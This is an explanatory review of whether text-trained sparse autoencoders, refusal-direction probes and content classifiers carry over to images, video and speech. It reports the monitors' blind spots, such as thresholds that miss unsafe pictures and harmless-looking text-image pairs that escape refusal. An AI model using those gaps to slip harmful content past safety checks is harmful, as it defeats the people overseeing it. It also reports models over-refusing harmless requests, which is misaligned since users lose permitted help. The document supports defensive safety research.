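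Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens in the earliest layers mostly resembled text from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. This could explain part of the poor fit in Gemma's early layers. An SAE for layer 1 was trained only on text at layer 1, so it would do badly on an image token that resembles text at layer 8. Applying the layer 8 SAE to the layer 1 image tokens would be a simple test of this.

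LLaMA is harder to explain this way, because Krojer and colleagues also found fitting words for most image tokens in the closely related LLaMA-3-8B. But an image token can carry a recognisable concept and still be a poor fit for a text SAE. Looking up the closest word works as long as the right words are closer than the wrong ones, even if none is very close, whereas an SAE has to rebuild the whole vector, including its length and anything in it that never occurs in text.

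Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached a similar conclusion by working from text to images. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its vector at that layer pointed the same way. If a different model recognised the result as Jupiter, the word's vector must have contained usable visual information. When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons and about 30% of the celebrations in images made from layer 1 vectors. Without that hint, it could reliably recognise only animals. These figures are a lower limit on how many of the vectors contained visual information, because an image may be unrecognisable only because the search for the right pixels failed.

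Before comparing the vectors, Wybitul and colleagues subtracted an average word vector from the word's vector and a plain grey image's vector from the image's vector. This step, which a text SAE lacks, removes much of what all words or all images have in common. A concept may therefore have similar vectors in images and text from the first layer, apart from a large constant offset that prevents the SAE from detecting the concept in images. If so, correcting for the offset could make existing text SAEs more useful on images with almost no extra work. This would be worth trying with Google's text SAEs for the Gemma 3 family.

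All of these experiments used still images. Krojer and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to speech, but an auditor can't infer from success with image patches that text features would also fit a recording.

### Training images to fit text features

Kravets and colleagues developed a method called VISTA that changes the image tokens to suit the SAE. As usual, they trained a projector to help the language model answer questions about pictures and caption them. They then added a second term to the loss:

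total loss = error in the text output + average of ‖image token − SAE's reconstruction of it‖²

The average covers the image tokens in the first five layers. The image encoder and the language model stay fixed, so the projector can reduce the second term only by producing tokens that the text features can reconstruct.

With this term, image tokens fitted the text SAEs from the first layer in both Gemma and LLaMA. The matching rate (the share of images where at least one of the three strongest features has a label that matches the image) roughly tripled on average for Gemma-2-2B with the DINOv2 image encoder. LLaMA reached a similar level.

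A high matching rate is not enough for monitoring. Suppose a picture shows a dog on a sofa with a knife beside it, and the three strongest features are "dog", "furniture" and "indoor scenes". This counts as a match, but those features would not reveal the knife to a monitor looking for weapons. To find out how often the SAE would detect knives, researchers would have to choose a knife feature in advance and measure its recall on pictures that contain knives.

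The steering experiments provide stronger evidence, because they test whether the language model uses the text directions when it reads a picture. Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs and selected the image tokens that covered one object, such as a cat. They either subtracted the text SAE's direction for "cat" from those tokens or added its direction for "dog", then asked the model what the picture showed. A language model gave 2 points if the description changed as intended without invented details, 1 if it changed but with them, and 0 if the change failed. The table shows the average scores for Gemma-2-2B with three image encoders.

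| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2 as the encoder, adding the text direction for a new object almost never worked with an ordinary projector but succeeded at least partly in 87 of 100 cases with VISTA. So after VISTA training, directions learned from text affect what the model reports seeing. The best existing methods, which steer the encoder using SAEs trained on images, scored 1.06 on removal and 0.99 on replacement.

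Subtracting a direction evidently does more than delete one concept, which the average doesn't show. In 49 of the 100 cases, the model stopped mentioning the object but invented something else. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch this way, for example, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf.

With CLIP, VISTA made steering slightly worse. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor localization. When a feature matched an object in the picture, the token that activated it most strongly lay within that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. Editing the tokens that cover an object does little if the information about it is elsewhere. Poor localization matters less for a monitor, which usually has to detect whether a harmful concept is present, not which patch contains it. CLIP's poor steering results are therefore not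 good evidence that a monitor would fail on it.

VISTA also had mixed effects on the models' ordinary abilities. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, LLaMA with DINOv2 improved from 41.0% to 51.6%, but Gemma-2-9B with CLIP fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. The declines may occur because the added term penalises anything in an image token that text features can't rebuild, which could lead the projector to discard visual details that have no counterpart in text.

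Rare concepts are a problem for the same reason. A text SAE can only detect concepts it has features for, and Kravets and colleagues warn that an unusual object may activate a broader feature instead. A picture of an uncommon weapon might activate only a "metal objects" feature. Concepts that a model can draw but not describe, a failure called modal aphasia, could be especially hard to find this way.

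VISTA reuses existing feature labels. Training the projector took about 200 to 290 hours of computing on A100 chips, much of which any projector would need. The researchers estimate that training Google's earlier set of Gemma SAEs took about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, and that relabelling the features of Gemma-2-2B alone would take around half a million requests to a language model. But VISTA has to be part of the model's training, so developers can use it, but not an outside auditor examining a finished model.

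### Training autoencoders on images

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and build SAEs that suit its images. Lee, Kwon and colleagues train one SAE per modality and then match their features. They run matching pictures and captions through both SAEs, as they did to measure distance, and use a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation. The matching doesn't change the features' directions. An auditor could then give an image feature the label of its text partner.

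They compared this with a single shared SAE and with two earlier methods that add a term to the shared SAE's loss to make matching pictures and captions activate the same features. All the methods used the same total number of parameters and the same CLIP vectors. The last column shows how often a picture's SAE features were closest to those of a correct caption.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first |
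|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy term | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse term | 0.105 | 7.1% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% |

Matching afterwards more than doubled the best earlier result without reducing reconstruction accuracy. The group-sparse method classified images slightly more accurately (26.6% against 25.1%) but had the highest reconstruction error. Even the best method ranked a correct caption first for only about one image in six, so much of the correspondence between images and words was still missing.

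Matching also depends on suitable pairs of pictures and captions. If a harmful concept rarely appears in them, the algorithm has little correlation to use. It pairs features one to one even when no good match exists, so an auditor would need to check the correlation before trusting a borrowed label. One-to-one pairing also fits poorly with the surfboard example, where a single image feature corresponded to several text features.

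Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, also trained a single SAE on image and text tokens inside the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They found that features were much less coherent on images than on text. They measured how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to each other, and an ordinary SAE at layer 15 scored 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images. A feature for park benches, for example, might also respond to patches of grass.

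Their remedy uses the fact that neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. They group patches into regions according to their position and how much attention they pay to each other, then add two penalties to the SAE's loss. One rises when a feature is active in several regions. If a feature is active on one patch in each of two regions, the penalty is (1 + 1)² = 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 if each region has its own feature. The other encourages patches in the same region to share features. Four patches that share one feature cost √4 = 2, whereas four patches with a different feature each cost 4. (These figures leave out the averaging over features and regions.)

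At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and reconstruction stayed almost perfect. Part of the gain in overlap follows from the method, because the scoring regions come from the same kind of grouping as the training regions. Agreement between modalities improved modestly, with the share of features that had consistent explanations for images and text rising by 4.3% at layer 5.

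These features are harder to label than text features because the evidence is fragments of pictures. When Liao and colleagues showed a vision-language model a set of fragments and asked what they had in common, it produced a valid summary for only 66.4% of features at layer 5. Describing each fragment separately and having a language model summarise the descriptions raised this to 98.8%. But a valid summary can still be wrong. If the model that describes the fragments can't recognise some kind of harmful image, the feature for it will get a misleading label, and an auditor searching the labels won't find it.

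## Whether harm probes built on text work on images and video

A monitor could detect harm using a single direction in the model's internal activity, without the thousands of labelled features in a sparse autoencoder, if harmful inputs lie further along that direction than harmless ones. The best-studied candidate is the refusal direction, which researchers usually derive from text because harmful images are harder to collect than harmful written requests.

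The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers record the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and calculate

d = (average h over refused harmful prompts) − (average h over accepted harmless prompts)

They then scale d to length 1. The projection of a new input onto this direction gives its harm score:

score = d · h

An input with a high score resembles the refused prompts along this one line. The score measures closeness to refusal, which a model may represent separately from harmfulness.

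Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of d to its hidden states, which makes it more likely to refuse. Much of the evidence on images comes from steering experiments, which measure how often the model refuses rather than how well the score detects harm.

### When every picture looks harmful

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, derived refusal directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions. They did this at every layer of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B. They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe pictures while steering them with

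new h = h + α (d · h) d

With α = 1, this doubles the input's existing projection. A positive score moves the model towards refusal and a negative one moves it towards acceptance, so a score with the wrong sign steers the model in the wrong direction.

At most layers, the models refused more unsafe pictures than safe ones, which means that the text-derived directions carried some signal about images. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe inputs. To find out why, D'Incà and colleagues compared the two kinds of picture using a separation score:

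separation = average cosine(h, d) for unsafe pictures − average cosine(h, d) for safe pictures

The score was low in all three models and close to zero in Gemma 3, where both safe and unsafe pictures projected strongly onto the refusal direction. Apparently, something all the pictures had in common happened to align with that direction.

They estimated this common component by running randomly coloured images with no meaningful content through each model and averaging the hidden states. They subtracted this average from the hidden state of every real picture, much as Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the vector for a grey image. After this re-centring, separation rose in all three models. In Gemma 3, unsafe pictures moved towards the refused text and safe pictures towards the accepted text.

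A made-up two-dimensional example shows how an offset can hide a safety difference. The refusal direction is d = (1, 0), so the first number in each vector is its position along that direction, and the second stands for everything else. Being harmful adds (2, 0) to a vector, and being a picture adds (6, 2).

| Input | Vector | Score | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.71 |
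| Harmful text | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Safe picture | (5, 3) | 5 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe picture | (7, 3) | 7 | 0.92 |
| Safe picture, re-centred | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.71 |
| Unsafe picture, re-centred | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |

A threshold of 0 classifies every text correctly but flags every picture as harmful. The separation score for pictures is 0.92 − 0.86 = 0.06. Subtracting the vector for a blank picture, (6, 2), from each picture's vector raises the score to 1.41.

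But the unsafe picture scores exactly 2 more than the safe one both before and after the subtraction. Subtracting the same vector from every picture changes where zero falls along d, but not the pictures' order or the distances between them. The cosines spread out because the vectors are much shorter without the shared component. The hidden states therefore already contained the safety information, and the errors came from using a threshold suited to text.

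### Setting the threshold

Researchers can miss this problem if they report only a probe's AUC. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks its inputs, so adding a constant to every picture's score leaves the AUC for pictures unchanged. In the example, that AUC is a perfect 1 with or without re-centring, even though without it the probe flags every safe picture at the text threshold.

The offset could also point the other way. If being a picture added (−6, 2), the safe and unsafe pictures would score −7 and −5, and the probe would flag neither. Missing unsafe pictures is more dangerous than flagging safe ones, and harder to notice. An operator would soon see that a monitor was flagging every picture, but if it flagged none, the operator might assume that none were unsafe.

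One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each modality. For pictures, it could be the score that only 1% of harmless pictures exceed. Setting this threshold doesn't require harmful pictures, but measuring recall does. Text thresholds aren't always reliable even on text. In Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, text probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless written prompts that sounded harmful.

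D'Incà and colleagues turned re-centring into a steering method called MARS. It works at one layer, chosen mainly by how well the refusal direction separates held-out text there, and calculates

corrected score = d · (h − average h for coloured images)

If the corrected score is positive, MARS moves h towards refusal by the distance from h to the nearer of the two text averages, regardless of how far above zero the score is. In effect, MARS contains a detector whose threshold is the score of an average blank picture.

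Five models were tested on captioning, with and without the correction. Each cell shows the percentage of safe pictures refused, then the percentage of unsafe pictures refused.

| Model | No steering | MARS without re-centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
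| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused almost everything. Re-centring made its refusals selective and helped InternVL nearly as much. In the two Qwen models, it reduced refusals of safe pictures but also cut refusals of unsafe ones by 15 to 19 percentage points. Moving a threshold would be expected to have the same effect, with fewer false alarms but more misses, so this is not clearly an improvement.

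The correction worked almost as well with eight coloured images as with 128. But a blank picture does not set the right threshold for every use. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe pictures in the captioning test, but its accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal. If they are right, harmless exam diagrams score higher than harmless photographs, and one threshold can't suit both.

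MARS also raised refusal rates on unsafe videos without using any video data. When harmless-sounding requests were paired with unsafe videos, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The video test measured refusals only on harmful cases, so it doesn't show how often the models would have refused harmless videos.

### Risks that barely register as refusal

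Re-centring helps only if unsafe inputs lie further along the refusal direction than safe ones, which may not be true for some combinations of text and image.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied harmless-sounding requests that an accompanying image makes risky. In one example, a user asks for tips on swapping the parts of a "mechanical item", and the photograph shows a firearm. They call the model's loss of caution in such cases cross-modal safety drift. In a pilot test, the model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text but only 53.3% when it was in the image.

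To see what changed inside the model, researchers compared pairs of inputs with the same unsafe picture and the same underlying intent, where only one request in each pair used openly harmful words. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two inputs were close together on an axis for general meaning but clearly apart on the refusal axis. The harmful words activated refusal much more strongly than the picture did without them.

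This fault differs from the one MARS corrects. In the earlier example, it would be as if the unsafe picture had the same vector as the safe one, (5, 3), so no threshold along d could separate them.

A monitor that reads the refusal direction is likely to do worst on the harmful requests that the model acts on, because the model has not refused them and their refusal scores will often be low. These are the only requests that count towards the miss rate m. A probe trained on labels for harmful content, instead of on refusals, might avoid this problem.

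Xiao and colleagues also inspected 200 of Qwen3-VL's failures. In 37%, the response did not mention the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to it but missed why it mattered. For example, it recognised the firearm and then gave advice on changing its parts. A probe for "firearm" might have worked in the second group even though a probe for refusal did not.

They attribute the weak refusal signal partly to attention. At the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text, while risky image tokens received 2.98% of the attention on the image. As with the Modality Dominance Index, token counts complicate the comparison. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word among ten would get 10% of the attention on text, and ten risky patches among 500 would get 2% of the attention on the image.

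Their steering results are more encouraging. They took the average hidden state for openly harmful text, subtracted the average for image-text cases that the model had failed to refuse, and added the result to new inputs. At certain layers before the refusal layers, this increased refusal much more for risky image-text pairs than for harmless ones. Since every input received the same vector, the difference in refusal must have come from the inputs. The models' hidden states evidently contained some information about the risk, even though it had not produced a refusal.

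After further training of this vector, with the model itself unchanged, unsafe responses by Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on SIUO, a test in which the text and the image are each harmless alone. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing more often. However, the training used 300 risky image-text pairs, so the method was not purely text-based. Adding a vector that makes a model more cautious also differs from detecting which inputs are dangerous.

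### Text-derived suppression and its side effects

A text-derived tool can reduce harm on images and still be badly calibrated. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, worked with individual neurons instead of a single direction. For each neuron, they took its highest activation on every example and calculated how well that value separated toxic examples from non-toxic ones, as an AUC. They then multiplied the activity of each neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

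λ = 2 (1 − AUC)

For example, a neuron with an AUC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its activity. They compared a version of this method fitted on text with their own version, fitted on images and text together. Both ran on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same 313 test examples.

| Fitted on | Harmful responses | Median response length | Responses under 50 tokens | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6% | 23 tokens | 161 of 313 | 78.7% |
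| Images and text | 6% | 88 tokens | 3 of 313 | 92.9% |

The first column of results gives the share of the model's answers that were harmful after the intervention, not the share of harmful inputs that the method detected. The unmodified model gave harmful answers about 45% of the time, so both versions greatly reduced harm. "General ability kept" is the score on MM-Vet, a test of visual questions, as a percentage of the unmodified model's score. The text-only version lowered the model's MM-Vet score by more than a fifth and cut many answers short. Its low harm rate may be partly due to those short answers, which have less room for harmful content.

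As with steering before re-centring, the text-derived intervention seems to have affected images too much. But the data used to fit the two versions differed in more than the use of images. The image-text examples included pictures from the same benchmark as the test, though not the same items, and LLaVA-1.5-7B had itself written some of the toxic responses. The image-text version's advantage could come from this closer match as well as from its use of images.

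### Comparing what the model predicts from each input

In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) developed FlowGuard, which checks whether a model combines text and images normally rather than learning what harm looks like in any modality. It runs the model three times and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the first token of its answer. It does not read hidden states, despite the word "Internal" in the paper's title.

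The first run uses only the question, the second uses the picture with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and the third uses the question and the picture together. If these runs give the probability distributions P_text, P_image and P_both, FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

- effect of the picture = KL(P_both ‖ P_text)
- effect of the question = KL(P_both ‖ P_image)
- agreement = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)
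- drop in uncertainty = ½ [H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both)

KL and JSD are standard measures of how much two distributions differ, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Normally, the model is less uncertain when given both inputs, so the last number is positive. In one test, it averaged +0.42 on harmless inputs and fell to −0.31 under an attack designed to make both inputs push the model towards the same harmful reply.

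FlowGuard learns the normal range of these numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs and flags inputs that fall outside it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it separated attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.942 and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. An attack that pairs a generic request with an image altered to carry the harmful content succeeded 87.0% of the time with no defence and 8.4% with FlowGuard. When Yeon and colleagues instead looked for unusual values in the model's final hidden states, the attack still succeeded 42.2% of the time. So a model's internal activity is not always a better signal than its predictions.

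FlowGuard also reduced harmful responses from 36.8% to 3.1% on ordinary requests from VLSU, a dataset in which text and image may be harmful only when combined. Unusually for a safety tool, it was somewhat weaker against attacks written entirely in text, where about 13% to 14% still succeeded, compared with 6% to 9% for attacks that used images.

The method detects unusual combinations rather than harm itself, and its baseline for what is normal comes from questions about everyday photographs. It worked fairly well on blurry pictures, but an operator whose users mostly upload scanned documents might need to recalibrate it. It is also much slower than a probe, at about 1.3 seconds per input, because it runs the model three times.

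### Speech, and the difference between steering and detection

The results for speech come closest to showing that text and another modality share one refusal direction. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) played Qwen2.5-Omni harmful and harmless prompts read by a synthetic voice. They then removed the refusal direction from one of the model's middle layers and measured how much this reduced its tendency to refuse. Removing a direction derived from written prompts had 99% of the effect of removing one derived from the recordings, although the two directions were not identical (cosine similarity 0.76).

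These recordings contained nothing that a transcript would miss, and the model may have relied on something like an internal transcript. The result therefore provides little evidence about harm conveyed by tone of voice or background sound. Foo and Lee did not test recordings of real people.

A probe can detect harmful input well at a layer where steering does almost nothing. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction derived from speech separated harmful recordings from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.997. But removing that direction at layer 8 had only about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

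The near-perfect AUC also needs some caution, because the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so a probe could partly tell them apart by their phrasing. When the researchers derived the layer 16 direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect of removing it shrank by about three quarters.

Changes in a model's leaning towards refusal also don't reliably predict what it will write. Removing the direction reduced this leaning by similar amounts in four audio models, but it turned 75% of the original refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and none in DeSTA2.5.

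This limits what an auditor can learn from MARS. Gemma 3 still answers more than half of the unsafe pictures, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether the corrected score missed them or detected them and the push was too weak. To measure how well a text-derived probe detects harmful images, researchers would have to fix its threshold in advance and count how many safe and unsafe pictures score above it.

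Still, text-based probes can probably be adapted to other modalities with little extra work. In several model families, text, images and speech share at least part of the refusal-related structure, and re-centring by subtracting the average for blank pictures makes much of it usable. But the experiments with text-derived refusal directions used only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard on a 70-billion-parameter model and the closed GPT-4.1-mini, with similar success, but those results are not evidence about text-derived probes. For such probes, the evidence from small models supports re-centring as a first correction, with a separate check on requests whose danger comes only from the picture.

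## Content classifiers and the modalities they cover

An operator can put a content classifier in front of any model, including a closed one, because a classifier, unlike a probe, doesn't need the model's hidden states. But many classifiers accept only text. To screen a picture or a recording, the operator can convert it to text first, run a separate classifier for each modality, or use one classifier that accepts them all.

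### Three ways to screen pictures and sound

Converting content to text takes the least extra work because existing text classifiers can then check it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations. According to *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to the model's system card (a developer's published safety report), OpenAI moderated transcripts of what the user and the model said.

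A transcript records little about speech beyond the words. "I know where you live" reads the same whether it comes from a neighbour offering a lift or from someone making a threat. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-4o System Card* that tests using synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. The model's own audio can also contain sound effects or an unexpected voice. A transcript would not reveal a change of voice, so OpenAI used additional classifiers to identify unwanted audio.

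Captions have a similar problem, since the captioning model determines which details are included. The caption "A man sits on a rooftop at sunset" may be accurate but omit that he is on the wrong side of the railing. A text classifier given only the caption cannot recover that detail.

Some screening methods skip the caption and use CLIP to compare the picture with written descriptions of harmful content. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, found that the scores of safe and unsafe pictures overlap in complex scenes, where a harmful object may be only a small part of the image. They instead compare individual patches with the descriptions and mask the suspicious ones. On one test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10.3% of responses were unsafe with their method, compared with 17.0% under the best earlier defence. The method also increases the model's attention to a safety instruction, so better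 detection may explain only part of the improvement.

Using a separate classifier for each modality allows each one to specialise. NudeNet, for instance, detects only nudity in images. But each added classifier raises the chance of a false alarm. If four classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless material, and their errors are independent, a harmless post checked by all four has a 3.9% chance of being flagged. Separate classifiers also cannot detect how the parts of a post relate to each other.

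A single classifier can in principle cover all modalities, but it needs suitable training examples. It may also be slow, particularly if it writes out its reasoning before classifying the content.

### When both halves are harmless

The "I want to fly" message beside a rooftop photograph is one example of harm that exists only in a combination. In another, from *OmniGuard*, someone asks "How to overcome obstacles" alongside a video of police on patrol. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, describe such cases using V for the visual input and T for the text:

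Risk(V) is low, Risk(T) is low, and Risk(V, T) ≠ Risk(V) + Risk(T)

Suppose separate classifiers give the rooftop and the message a risk of 0.4 each, and the system flags anything above 0.7. Both pass. Adding the scores gives 0.8, which would catch this pair, but addition can't work in general. Consider four invented posts aimed at people with diabetes:

| Text | Picture of insulin | Picture of bleach |
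|---|---|---|
| "Keep taking this" | Harmless | Harmful |
| "Stop taking this" | Harmful | Harmless |

The classifier can flag both harmful posts only if the two text scores and two picture scores add up to more than twice the threshold, but it can pass both harmless posts only if the same four scores add up to no more than that. No set of scores can meet both conditions, so the classifier has to interpret the text and the picture together.

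### OmniGuard's results by modality

*OmniGuard* tests the single-classifier approach. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepted text, images, video and audio, on more than 210,000 safety examples. Larger models wrote an explanation of the correct verdict for each example. Text makes up about 60% of the training sources they list, video 24%, audio 9%, images 6%, and text paired with an image less than 1%.

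The guards were tested on 15 benchmarks, 12 of which use a single modality. The table gives average F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version on those 12.

| Modality | Benchmarks | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Images | 3 | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| Video | 2 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 2 | 54.8 | 65.8 |

Scores rose for every modality, and the image score nearly reached the text score. But for each of the three image datasets, the paper lists the same number of training examples as test examples. This may be a clerical error, but if the guard trained on the test images, its image score is too high.

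The audio average combines two very different results. The guard had an F1 of 87.8 on harmful and harmless prompts read aloud by a synthetic voice, but 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of recordings labelled for toxic speech. The synthetic recordings began as text, so a transcript would have lost little or nothing. MuTox is closer to what a moderator might hear, but it tests for toxic speech, such as insults, rather than harmful requests.

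F1 alone doesn't show how much toxic speech the guard missed. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + misses + false alarms)

The published accuracy figures help narrow down how many toxic clips *OmniGuard* missed. The guard was 75.4% accurate on 1,945 MuTox clips, so it made about 478 errors, and its F1 of 43.7 then implies about 186 correct flags. The same calculation for Qwen-Audio, a weaker model that flagged almost everything, gives about 307 correct flags. If both models were tested on the same clips, at least 307 were toxic, and *OmniGuard* missed at least 121 of them, or 39%. Zhu and colleagues compared their guard only with models that process audio directly, so a guard that used transcripts might have done better or worse.

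The three remaining benchmarks pair text with an image, a video or an audio recording. Training with written explanations improved accuracy on all three, whereas training on the labels alone reduced it on the video and audio pairs. Combined harm may be hard to learn from an "unsafe" label alone, because the label doesn't show which parts combine to cause the harm. These benchmarks contain no safe examples, and Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for them. A guard that flagged everything would score 100%, so the gains could come partly from flagging more inputs of any kind.

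### Leaving one modality out of training

Zhu and colleagues also trained four versions of the guard, each without one of the four modalities, and tested all of them on every modality. These are the F1 scores:

| Modality tested | Included in safety training | Left out of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

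Zhu and colleagues report that leaving a modality out of training lowered the average score from 81.8 to 79.4, but those averages match only the first three rows of their table, which exclude audio. With audio included, the averages are 77.5 and 75.8. The drop is small either way, which is good evidence that the model can apply what it learns about harm in one modality to another.

Audio scored slightly higher without audio training because of how the middle column is calculated. Each figure there averages the scores of three versions of the guard, each trained without some modality other than the one being tested. The version trained without text did worse on the read-aloud prompts, which lowered the audio average. Written examples evidently help a guard judge the same kind of request when someone speaks it.

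A fairer comparison is with the guard trained on everything, which scored 65.8 on audio. The original model scored 54.8 and the version without audio training scored 65.1, so about ten of the eleven points gained came from training on text, images and video. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the scores in the two experiments don't always match. Text, for example, averages 77.2 in the main results and 88.1 here.

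The audio scores were just as weak when the guard was trained on audio, so poor transfer is not the main reason for them. Qwen2.5-Omni may not be good enough at detecting what makes speech toxic, and 23,600 audio examples may have been too few to change that. Noisy labels in MuTox could also be responsible.

The experiment's implications for a classifier "never trained on audio" depend on whether the underlying model can already process sound. If it can, safety training on other modalities may bring the classifier close to the best performance it could reach with audio examples, though that performance may still be poor. If the underlying model has never processed sound, the experiment doesn't apply. Such a classifier can't accept a recording and would have to rely on a transcript.

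Even a classifier that officially accepts a modality may fail on it. When Zhu and colleagues gave pictures alone to Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's safety classifier for conversations that include images, it classified every picture as safe, so its F1 was zero on all three image benchmarks. Its accuracy still averaged 64.2% because most of the pictures were safe.

### Scores inflated by one modality

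A multimodal safety test can also make a model look better than it is. If the text of a request contains an obvious threat, the model can refuse without using the attached image. Liu and colleagues call this a unimodal shortcut, and they suspect it explains some of the very high scores on standard safety tests, including those Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. In a hypothetical test where 85 of 100 harmful text-image pairs contain an obviously harmful phrase, a text classifier that never receives the images could score 85% while missing all of the other 15.

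*CSR-Bench* is designed to remove these shortcuts. It has 7,405 text-image pairs, but about three quarters of them test whether misleading text makes a model answer incorrectly about a picture. The safety part has 1,087 pairs in which the text and the image are each meant to look harmless alone. People checked the examples, and GPT-5-Nano judged the answers of 16 chat models.

Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to 66.6% of the safety pairs. It did worst, at 40.5%, when a safe response meant withholding practical help with something harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best overall safety score, 70.3%, but did worst on harmless requests that looked suspicious. It answered 63.1% of them normally, compared with Gemini's 93.4%. Some of Qwen's apparent safety may therefore come from refusing whenever a sensitive word appears.

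To separate the effect of the picture from the difficulty of the request, Liu and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite each pair as a single sentence. On the safety questions, 12 of the 13 models in this comparison did worse with the picture than with the sentence, and the average difference was 6.8 percentage points. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.9% with the picture and 63.2% with the sentence.

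The rewritten sentence also makes the task easier, because another model has already connected the picture to the text. The difference therefore reflects the difficulty of both interpreting the picture and relating it to the text. Many models did poorly even on the rewritten sentences, so some of these requests are hard to judge in any form.

These results support the suspicion that scores are inflated but don't prove it. *CSR-Bench* uses different requests from the standard tests, and they may be harder, so a lower score could reflect either the missing shortcuts or the added difficulty. It also tests chat models, not classifiers, though a classifier could use the same shortcut.

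### Separate labels for text and images

Training labels can encourage this shortcut. Real harmful images are hard to collect, so researchers often rewrite an ordinary caption to make it harmful, generate a picture from it and label the pair unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating theatre may produce disturbing surgical images.

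Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, labelled the text and image of each generated pair separately:

| | Safe image | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe text | 30.5% | 52.3% |

Labeling every generated pair unsafe would have been wrong for the text, the image, or both in 47.7% of the pairs. The table also shows why a classifier trained on such pairs might neglect images. Among the pairs with an unsafe text or image, the text is unsafe in 91% and the image in only 67%. A classifier could get most of the answers right from the text alone, which would leave little training error from which to learn about images.

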